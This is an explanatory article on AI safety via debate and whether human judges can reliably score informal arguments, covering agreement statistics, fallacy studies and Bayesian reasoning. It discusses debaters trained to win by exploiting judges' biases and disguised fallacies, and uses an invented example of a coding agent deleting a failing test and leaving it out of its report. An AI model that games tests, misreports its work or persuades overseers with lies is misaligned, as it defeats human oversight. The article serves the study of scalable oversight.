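# Can human judges reliably score informal arguments in AI debate?

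## What does AI debate ask of a human judge?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, usually a person, who picks a winner. The developer then rewards the winning side in training or accepts its answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate what a system does and the system learns to do more of what they rate highly. People can see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip even if they could never control it through one, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a long technical answer. The system then learns that the flaw doesn't lower its score. In debate, a second system has a reason to point out the flaw.

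### The debate game

Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, and each system learns whatever raises its chance of winning. Training repeats this over many questions, with the same model playing both sides. Because human time is expensive, another model that predicts human verdicts can replace the judge in most games. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

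Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice takes the lead by objecting that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, but Bob regains it by replying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns. The judge has changed sides twice by then, which is why the debate does not end when the judge feels they have heard enough. The judge hears only this one line of argument, and nothing about beaches, fares or the weather by month, on the assumption that a debater with a better line would have used it.

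This assumption gives short debates their theoretical power. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, with H = 1 when the judge sides with Alice. Under perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". Irving and colleagues proved that with a suitable fast algorithm as judge, and a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge of the same speed who checks one unopposed answer reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

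They offer this as an analogy, and much of it depends on the judge. In the proof, the designer chooses H, but with a human judge, H is whatever a particular reader happens to conclude, and both debaters choose their statements to suit it. If the reader misjudges certain kinds of argument, well-trained debaters will find them.

### The premise about lying

AI debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical question. For the claim to hold, the lie must have a flaw that a short statement can expose, the opposing system must find that flaw, and the judge must change the verdict on hearing about it. If one system clearly exposes a lie but the judge still accepts it because it fits what the judge already thought, training rewards the lie. The claim is therefore partly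 about human psychology, namely that people who hear a false argument and a sound rebuttal will usually prefer the rebuttal.

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and about debates that depend on concepts the judge has never encountered. Their early experiments hardly tested either concern. In one, the judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. In another, played only informally, people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest side usually won. Each debater in that game could reveal one pixel and could not fake it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon questioned whether debate's premise holds when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are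 better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made the worry more precise by proposing to grade a debate design on the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The most persuasive answer is also the most accurate when it is clear who won, as with a system of equations or a game of Go, but they warned that a compelling lie may win a debate about which restaurant or immigration policy to choose. In their simplest model, debate always reaches the truth if there are enough rounds to reveal every relevant fact. But that model assumes the judge can test a disputed fact and draws the correct conclusion from everything revealed, so it does not show whether a human could judge reliably.

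Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out will reach better answers than they could have alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. This suggests that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and backfires below it. They called the threshold an intuition and did not know whether people are above or below it.

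"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" calls for social scientists to study how well a randomly chosen, untrained person judges debates, whether good judges can be told from bad ones (ideally without an independent source of truth), and whether the skill carries over between subjects and can be taught. It also asks which kinds of question people answer well, whether restrictions on the debaters, such as a calm and factual style, would make judging easier, and whether groups judge better than individuals. The proposal follows research on forecasting, which had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals do. The hope was that debate would have "superjudges" too.

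Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge. In one of their own informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. They let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge who read it picked the honest side. Two debates are too few to show how often judges err, but the first shows that a lie can win without being especially good when the judge misunderstands the question.

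Much of this programme is still open. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the human judgements behind AI training "strikingly under-examined". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds on Irving and Askell's questions in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, and still asks whether it helps to weight judges by their confidence, let them confer or give them more time.

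### Informal arguments

An informal argument gives reasons in ordinary language that make a conclusion more or less likely, and nobody can check it step by step like a proof. In an invented example, an AI agent that writes software on its own has deleted a failing test, and two debaters dispute whether it did so to hide a fault. One argues that it did, because the agent deleted the test two minutes after it failed and didn't mention the deletion in its report to the user. The other replies that the test duplicated one that is still in place, and that the report left out a dozen other minor cleanups.

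Each of these points is evidence, but none is conclusive. How much the timing should count depends on how often such agents tidy up just after a failure, which the judge knows only vaguely at best. Someone who accepts the whole reply could still reasonably suspect the agent.

A single false step invalidates a proof. Irving and colleagues wanted a similar rule for debate, so that a debater who exposes one flaw wins even if the opponent's other points stand. They recognized that this rule works poorly when a case adds up many weak pieces of evidence, so they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. A weak point would then be open to attack only if the debater had overstated it. Irving and colleagues also conceded that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

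Most of the questions for which developers might want debate resemble the deleted test. Nobody can try two immigration policies on the same country in the same decade, so the case for either relies on other countries, other years and guesses about what carries over. Research plans have a similar problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing is fuzzy, and so is deciding whether an AI system is safe. A developer cannot put the system where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so someone has to judge from substitutes, such as tests of honesty, how the system would behave there. Bowkis and colleagues add that several reassuring results may share one mistaken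 assumption, so a judge cannot simply count them.

### Claims the judge cannot check

A claim is unverifiable if the judge cannot check it while judging, even if someone else could. The dispute over the deleted test contains three different kinds. The first is whether a duplicate of the test exists, which any engineer with access to the code can find out but the judge cannot. The second is whether the agent deleted the test *in order to* hide the fault, which perhaps nobody can settle yet, even with full access. The third is whether leaving such a deletion out of a report is dishonest or only brief. That depends on values, so two people who agree on every fact may still disagree.

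The difference matters because researchers test debate mainly by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known right answer. Guessing between two answers would score 50% on average. Researchers can therefore score only claims whose answer somebody already knows. Some hide a text from the judge and ask about its contents. Others choose obscure facts. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology.

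Irving and Askell recognized the tension between their first requirement for an experiment, that the answers be known, and their aim of using debate for problems that have no other source of truth. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. She said the tests had clearly right and wrong answers, which many real questions lack.

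Judges can be partly tested even on questions with no known answer. In one trial, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, Irving and Askell had no proven answer, so they treated the shared opinion of the two expert debaters as correct. For questions about values, they pointed to a study in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés with white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicant deserves a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so a debate about such résumés could show whether judges keep that bias, though not whether they choose the right applicant.

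The theory has the same gap. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests designing debates to tolerate a certain rate of human error. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure that rate on questions without a known answer. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams who have more time. That helps where extra effort brings people closer to the truth, which is hard to confirm on an open question.

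Conclusions about unsettled claims and value claims are therefore extrapolated from experiments on claims with known answers, and may well be too optimistic. In a typical experiment, the honest debater can point to a definite fact because the experimenter chose a question that has one, but on an open question the honest debater may only be able to weigh the same evidence better. Judges may not keep scoring as well even on claims with known answers. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzes earlier tests of simple oversight methods, in which the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

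### Measuring a judge

Judges' accuracy in debate needs a baseline, which is usually consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to everyday use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, so the gap between debate and consultancy gives some idea of how much an opponent improves accuracy. Carro and colleagues also recorded each judge's answer before the debate began, because any method looks good when the judge already knew the answer.

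Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right in 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence. With such judges, a developer could set aside the low-confidence verdicts and train only on the rest.

Judges make random and systematic errors, which call for different remedies. Random errors differ from judge to judge, and pooling verdicts tends to cancel them out. If each of eleven judges has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. Systematic errors are those most judges make in the same direction on the same kind of question, and pooling does not remove them. If each of those eleven judges has only a 40% chance of being right on a question, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge.

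Agreement is the extent to which different judges give the same verdict or score to the same argument. Unlike accuracy and calibration, it needs no answer key, so researchers can measure it on unsettled questions and questions of value. But high agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence for it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A panel of physicists asked in 1880 whether the aether existed would probably have had high agreement on the wrong answer.

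## Do judges agree on which argument is stronger?

If two judges would give opposite verdicts on the same debate, the winner depends on which judge the developer happened to ask, and the debaters learn little from the reward. Counting how often judges agree can be misleading, because judges who pay no attention also agree some of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two judges label the same 100 arguments as strong or weak, and each calls 80 of them strong:

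| | Judge B: strong | Judge B: weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: strong | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Judge A: weak | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 66 + 6 = 72 arguments, which sounds respectable. But if each had handed out the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

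κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it is 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125. If each judge had called only half the arguments strong, the same 72% would have given a kappa of 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges, allows for missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.13.

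Kappa can get close to 1 when judges have a definite list of things to check. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems for robots respond to hazards, two experts independently decided whether each response identified the source of the risk and chose a suitable next action, among other points. Their kappa was at least 0.97 on every point.

Low agreement between judges limits their average accuracy. Suppose two judges decide the same debates, each with two possible answers, one of them right, and agree on a share *a* of them. Exactly one judge is right when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree, so their average accuracy must lie between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. If they agree on 60% of debates, they cannot average more than 80% accuracy. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since judges who agree on every debate could have any accuracy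 from 0% to 100%.

### One argument or two

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, which IBM researchers gathered while building Project Debater, a system that debated people live. Ten online workers read each argument and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech, regardless of their own opinion on the topic. They agreed little, with an average kappa of only 0.12. When they marked whether each argument supported or opposed the topic, kappa was 0.83, so they evidently understood the arguments but had different ideas of what made one good enough to recommend.

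Some of that disagreement may be about how good an argument must be to get a yes. If one worker says yes to 80% of arguments and another to 40%, they must disagree on at least 40% of the arguments, even if both would rank them in the same order. Asking workers which of two arguments is better avoids this problem.

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had workers judge arguments from a collection of about 6,300, both one at a time and in pairs. Kappa was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. The comparison favours pairs, though, because Toledo and colleagues chose pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and dropped workers who agreed too little with the others on pairs. They also asked which argument most people would prefer, so the workers were predicting the majority's view instead of giving their own.

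Still, the choices were fairly stable. When new workers judged 500 of the clearer pairs a few months later, the share preferring each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, the scores from two halves of the same group correlated at 0.53. The choices also mostly formed a consistent ranking. In 96% of the triplets Toledo and colleagues could check, if workers preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C.

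In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) used pairs for the same reason. They took 16,927 pairs of arguments from debate websites and had five workers judge each. They used a statistical model to estimate the right label for each pair and each worker's reliability, rather than reporting kappa, whose suitability for crowdsourced work was disputed. In a pilot, the most reliable worker on each pair matched the estimated label 93.5% of the time. A typical worker would probably have matched it less often, and the model had estimated the labels from the workers' own votes.

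A debate verdict is also a choice between two sides, so it should benefit from the same effect. But in both of these collections, the two arguments in a pair supported the same side, so that the workers' own opinions wouldn't affect the comparison. Debaters argue for opposite answers, and the judge's opinion can favour one of them. Habernal and Gurevych also told workers not to judge whether the claim was true, but a debate judge has to decide that.

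Close contests are also harder to judge. Gretz and colleagues compared their averaged scores with workers' new choices between pairs of arguments. When the scores differed by more than 0.75, the workers always preferred the argument with the higher score. When they differed by 0.25 or less, the workers preferred it only 66% of the time, even after the researchers discarded pairs that split the workers too evenly. In debate training, the same model argues both sides, so many contests may be close.

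### Longer speeches and separate qualities

Short arguments leave out much of what a debate judge has to weigh. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed ratings of 631 opening speeches of about 600 words, some by expert human debaters and others by computer programs. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged below 0.5 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A few AI models agreed with the human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other.

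Among the AI judges, strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, which reduced their kappa. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were spread more like human scores, although the larger model ranked the speeches more like people did. Differences in strictness matter if a developer rewards debaters by the size of a score, but not if the developer only needs to know which side won.

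A single score also mixes several qualities. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) separated 15 of them and collected ratings of 320 arguments on each. The qualities are logical (whether the reasons support the conclusion), rhetorical (whether the argument persuades) or dialectical (whether it helps people resolve a disagreement). *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) cites this work for the view that people differ less over whether an argument helps a discussion move towards agreement than over whether it is effective. Debate judges might therefore be more consistent if asked a narrower question than "who argued better?"

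### Experts on research proposals

Experts can disagree almost as much as online workers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers judge research proposals written by an AI model, so that they could test whether other models shared the researchers' preferences. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair who had not taken part in that discussion:

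| Preferences counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where researchers reported strong confidence, which they did in 65 of 353 comparisons after discussion.

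For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, where the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Using the 85 pairs they could check, they estimated that other researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. For each proposal, they drew a random score from a researcher in the other discussion pair, so the scores for the two proposals could come from different people. A stricter check used only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and gave 83%.

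The 77% measures agreement, since each label is one researcher's preference, though Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of expert accuracy. If chance is 50%, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. It covers only the pairs on which someone had a clear and confident preference. A developer choosing between research plans would also have to decide the other cases, on which the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance.

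Recordings of the discussions suggest that an opposing debater might be able to resolve some disagreements. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A debater could point out either. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% from different views of how much weight to give importance, feasibility and novelty. A debater could argue about these, but may have nothing decisive to show the judge.

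The researchers may also have had too little time. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found higher agreement on scientific proposals that addressed the same research question. Individual reviewers ranked two proposals in the same order as a panel of reviewers 83% of the time, but picked the panel's favourite only 70% of the time. It is easier to match a panel's average than another person's opinion, because averaging removes some individual quirks.

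### Agreement on philosophical arguments

Experts can agree closely about informal arguments if they put in enough work. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, which have no agreed way to settle questions. They reasoned that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is good. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the text and how successfully it attacks that target.

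In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what she believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, since this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

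To test agreement more widely, four to six raters independently scored a random sample of 52 critiques, then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours. They were to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the separate qualities, each rater's scores differed from the final group average by about 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The raters largely agreed even on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some accepted and others rejected.

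The three large disagreements that remained were about what a text meant, how compelling an imagined example was, and whether the text had already allowed for the objection. Overall, differences of interpretation caused more disagreement than differences of philosophical opinion. This is encouraging for debate, because debaters can clarify what they mean if the judge asks. But the raters were a few specialists, several of whom had built the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about the underlying philosophy.

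Even these ratings contain noise. By 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 arguments. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimated that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100 against the human ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, this score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so the best possible ratings would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ones.

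### Averaging several judges

Averaging makes scores more repeatable. Think of each judge's score as a part that all judges share plus a part peculiar to that judge. The reliability of one judge, r, is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, which is also the correlation to expect between two judges. Averaging k judges leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by k, provided the individual parts are independent. The reliability of the average is then

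R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of several judges' average score from the reliability of a single judge. If one judge's reliability is 0.3, the average of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68. Ten judges reach 0.81, and it takes 21 to reach 0.9.

The formula's predictions match real ratings well. If we treat the kappa of 0.12 from Gretz and colleagues as a rough estimate of one worker's reliability, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 between the average scores of two groups of five workers. When they randomly split their ten workers into two groups of five, the correlation was 0.42. With a single-worker reliability of 0.12, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would require 66 workers per argument.

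High reliability means that another panel drawn from the same population would give similar scores, but those scores can still be wrong because the part that judges share includes systematic errors. If the shared part correlates with the truth at ρ, the average of k judges correlates with the truth at ρ√R, where R is the reliability of that average. With ρ = 0.5 and a single-judge reliability of r = 0.3, one judge's scores correlate with the truth at 0.27 and the average of five at 0.41, and adding more judges cannot raise the correlation above 0.5.

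Averaging can also hide a real difference of opinion. If half the judges give a proposal 5 because they value novelty and half give it 1 because they value feasibility, the average of 3 matches neither group's view. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* favours datasets that keep each person's ratings, so researchers can model such differences.

Training on many debates has much the same effect as averaging several judges' verdicts, even with only one judge per debate. A model trained to predict verdicts from many judges will mostly learn what the judges have in common, so disagreement between them mainly makes training slower and more expensive.

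## How well do people detect fallacies?

A fallacy is an argument that seems sound but isn't. If most judges fall for the same fallacy, pooling their verdicts won't correct the error, and debaters trained to win will learn to use it. To study how people respond to fallacies, researchers mainly test either whether people object when a speaker breaks the rules of a fair discussion or whether they give an argument the weight it deserves as evidence. These standards sometimes conflict, so a person can do badly by one and well by the other.

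### Rating remarks in short dialogues

Pragma-dialectics, a theory from the University of Amsterdam, treats argument as a joint attempt to settle a disagreement on its merits. It sets rules for doing so and defines a fallacy as any move that breaks one. The "freedom rule", for instance, forbids either side from using threats, insults or other means to stop the other from stating or doubting a view.

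*Fallacies and judgments of reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) reports about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy, which tested whether ordinary people accept such rules. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last remark on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, A says that a Ford drives better, and B makes a direct personal attack by answering that A doesn't know the first thing about cars. In another, A recommends a company for repairing the dikes, and B attacks A's motives by pointing out that it belongs to A's father-in-law. In a third, A criticizes B's statistics, and B commits the "you too" fallacy by replying that A's own are no better.

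Participants also rated sound remarks, some of which were just as personal. When one researcher claims impeccable scientific integrity, for example, the other may fairly mention two occasions on which the first tampered with results. These are some of the average ratings from *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (2011), in which van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels summarize the project:

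| Type of fallacy | Fallacious remark | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Attack on motives | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| "It can't be true, because that would be bad" | 3.92 | 4.39 |
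| "You too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

People rated every type of fallacy below its sound counterpart, and the "you too" reply was the only fallacy they rated above the midpoint of the scale. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, reports that further tests ruled out impoliteness as the reason for the low ratings of personal attacks.

People rated personal attacks in the same order in the original study and all eight replications, which included samples from Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. They rated direct attacks lowest, then attacks on motives, then "you too" replies, and they rated sound remarks highest. The average rating for "you too" replies ranged from 3.82 to 4.54. In a separate experiment with 56 secondary school pupils, van Eemeren and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of "you too"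 replies and sound ones.

People also failed to distinguish the fallacy "it can't be true, because that would be bad" from a sound argument that resembles it. In the case of the AI agent that deleted a failing test, a debater might argue that the agent can't have been hiding a fault, because then nobody could trust the rest of its work. This is a fallacy, since an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a claim false. A sound argument would be that if the agent had been hiding a fault, it would also have erased the log, and the log is still there. Both arguments reject the claim because of a consequence, but the second does so because there is evidence that the consequence didn't happen, not because it would be bad. Zenker (2010), in *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?*, concludes that people without training can't reliably tell the two apart.

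Zenker also notes that a typical experiment had about 50 participants, mostly young students, and used "conspicuously simple" dialogues. He expects people to do worse with more realistic material. Participants were also more lenient towards a fallacy when they agreed with the view it supported, and they knew which remark to rate. Garssen notes that the project measured what people think of clear fallacies, not whether they recognize them. A debate judge has to find the bad step in a long exchange, and neither debater will present it as a clear case.

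### Fallacies that look like fair criticism

Although people consistently object to fallacies, many fallacies go unchallenged in everyday argument. Van Eemeren and colleagues attribute this to how closely most fallacies resemble sound moves. For example, a fallacious appeal to authority is easy to confuse with the many appeals to authority that are fine. Listeners also tend to presume that a speaker is being reasonable.

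Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, tested this explanation with threats. In one open threat, an employee whose boss has refused a promotion mentions knowing about the boss's creative tax returns. The disguised threats took the form of friendly advice, in which the bad outcome seems to have nothing to do with the speaker. When an actress says she hates her costume, the stage manager advises her to wear it, since it would be a nuisance to look for another lead. The first experiment had 93 school pupils and the second had 128 vocational students, who read a new set of dialogues:

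| Type of remark | School pupils | Vocational students |
|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| Disguised threat | 4.39 | 3.76 |
| Sound argument from consequences | 5.74 | 5.58 |
| Other sound argument | 5.17 | 5.59 |

Disguising threats as advice moved their ratings from clearly unreasonable to roughly neutral. This closed about 60% of the gap between open threats and sound arguments in the first experiment and 36% in the second. *For your own good*, a 2026 replication in China, confirmed that people find a threat more reasonable when it can pass for advice.

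In *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels found that participants judged personal attacks less unreasonable when they were disguised as critical questions about the other person's expertise. As with threats, the ratings for disguised attacks were close to the midpoint of the scale. Ervas and Mosca found that fallacious personal attacks were more persuasive with familiar, positive metaphors than with novel, negative ones.

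Garssen explains how the same sentence can be fair in one conversation and fallacious in another. If a speaker says "trust me, I know this field", an opponent may fairly reply that the speaker knows nothing about it, because the speaker used expertise as a reason. If the speaker gave other reasons instead, the same reply is fallacious because it avoids them. To tell the difference, a listener has to remember which reasons the speaker gave.

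In Garssen's example, from a dispute on Dutch television, a journalist had called a lawyer's choice of clients immoral, and the lawyer replied that the journalist was a mere quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. The journalist had never claimed legal expertise, so the reply was a fallacy by Garssen's test. Neither the interviewer nor later commentators objected, and Garssen infers from this that the fallacy worked. They may have had other reasons to stay silent, but people watching an argument live have little time to check what each side claimed.

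Training in AI debate would tend to favour disguised fallacies over open ones, because an open fallacy gives the judge an easy reason to vote against the debater who uses it. An opponent can help the judge by pointing out the disguise. However, researchers have shown that disguise makes fallacies harder to detect only in the case of threats and personal attacks, and a debate about a technical question is more likely to depend on a false analogy or a misleading statistic. Disguise probably makes those harder to detect too, since good and bad analogies also look alike.

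### Fallacies as weak evidence

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, instead ask how much an argument should change someone's mind. They treat the classic fallacies as forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they exist" is a very weak argument. "No test has found that this drug does harm, so it is safe" has much the same form, and regulators rely on something like it. Formal logic can't explain this difference in strength because neither conclusion follows with certainty.

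Probability theory can explain it. Bayes' rule gives the belief a person should hold after seeing some evidence, based on what they believed before and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. For the drug,

P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) / [P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | harmful) × P(harmful)],

where "clean" means that testing found no harm. Suppose someone thinks at first that the drug is as likely to be safe as harmful, so both priors are 0.5. A safe drug has a 0.95 chance of a clean result, since tests occasionally raise a false alarm. If a harmful drug would pass a single test with probability 0.3, a clean result should raise belief in safety to

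0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.76.

Now suppose the drug has been through many tests, and a harmful drug would have only a 0.02 chance of passing them all. If a safe drug's chance is still 0.95, belief that the drug is safe rises to 0.98. The form of the argument hasn't changed, but the clean result is now about 48 times as likely for a safe drug as for a harmful one, up from about three times.

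The number of tests matters less than what they can detect. If a harmful drug passes each test independently with probability 0.3, its chance of passing four is below 0.01. But if a tenth of harmful drugs cause damage that none of the tests can detect, a harmful drug's chance of passing all the tests is at least 0.1, however many there are. With the other numbers unchanged, confidence that the drug is safe can't rise above about 0.90.

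The same numbers show why evidence of harm is often more convincing than a lack of it. In the single-test case, a bad result would raise belief in harm from 0.5 to 0.93, while a clean result would raise belief in safety from 0.5 to only 0.76. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) found that people rate positive arguments of this kind as more convincing than negative ones. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general condition. With even priors and a test that does better than chance, a positive result is stronger when the test is better at clearing safe drugs than at catching harmful ones. The single test meets this condition because it clears 95% of safe drugs but catches only 70% of harmful ones. The large set of tests catches 98% of harmful drugs, so a clean result becomes slightly stronger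 than a bad one.

AI debate depends on an argument from ignorance. When a claim survives attack by a capable opponent, the judge concludes that it is probably true because nobody has shown it to be false. If 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones survive, survival should raise an undecided judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.76. If the opponent is so bad at finding flaws that 90% of false claims survive, belief should rise only to 0.51. The judge therefore needs to estimate how often the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, and the debater defending the claim has an incentive to make the judge overestimate it.

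### The ghosts objection

The drug example concludes that something (harm) is absent because nobody has found it, while the argument about ghosts concludes that something exists because nobody has shown that it doesn't. Hahn and colleagues argue that even the second kind can be a good argument, as long as the source would have said so if the thing didn't exist. They are replying to the objection that perhaps only the second kind is the true fallacy, which would make the drug example too easy.

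Their example is a staff picnic. You ask the organizer whether Smith is coming, and she or he answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith must be coming. In between, the chance that he is coming depends on the share *r* of those invited who have replied. It is 1/(2 − r) if Smith was equally likely to come or not before any replies, and if people who are coming are as likely to reply as people who aren't. The chance is then 0.5 when nobody has replied, 0.67 when half have and 0.91 when 90% have. The ghosts argument fails because nobody has a list of everything that doesn't exist.

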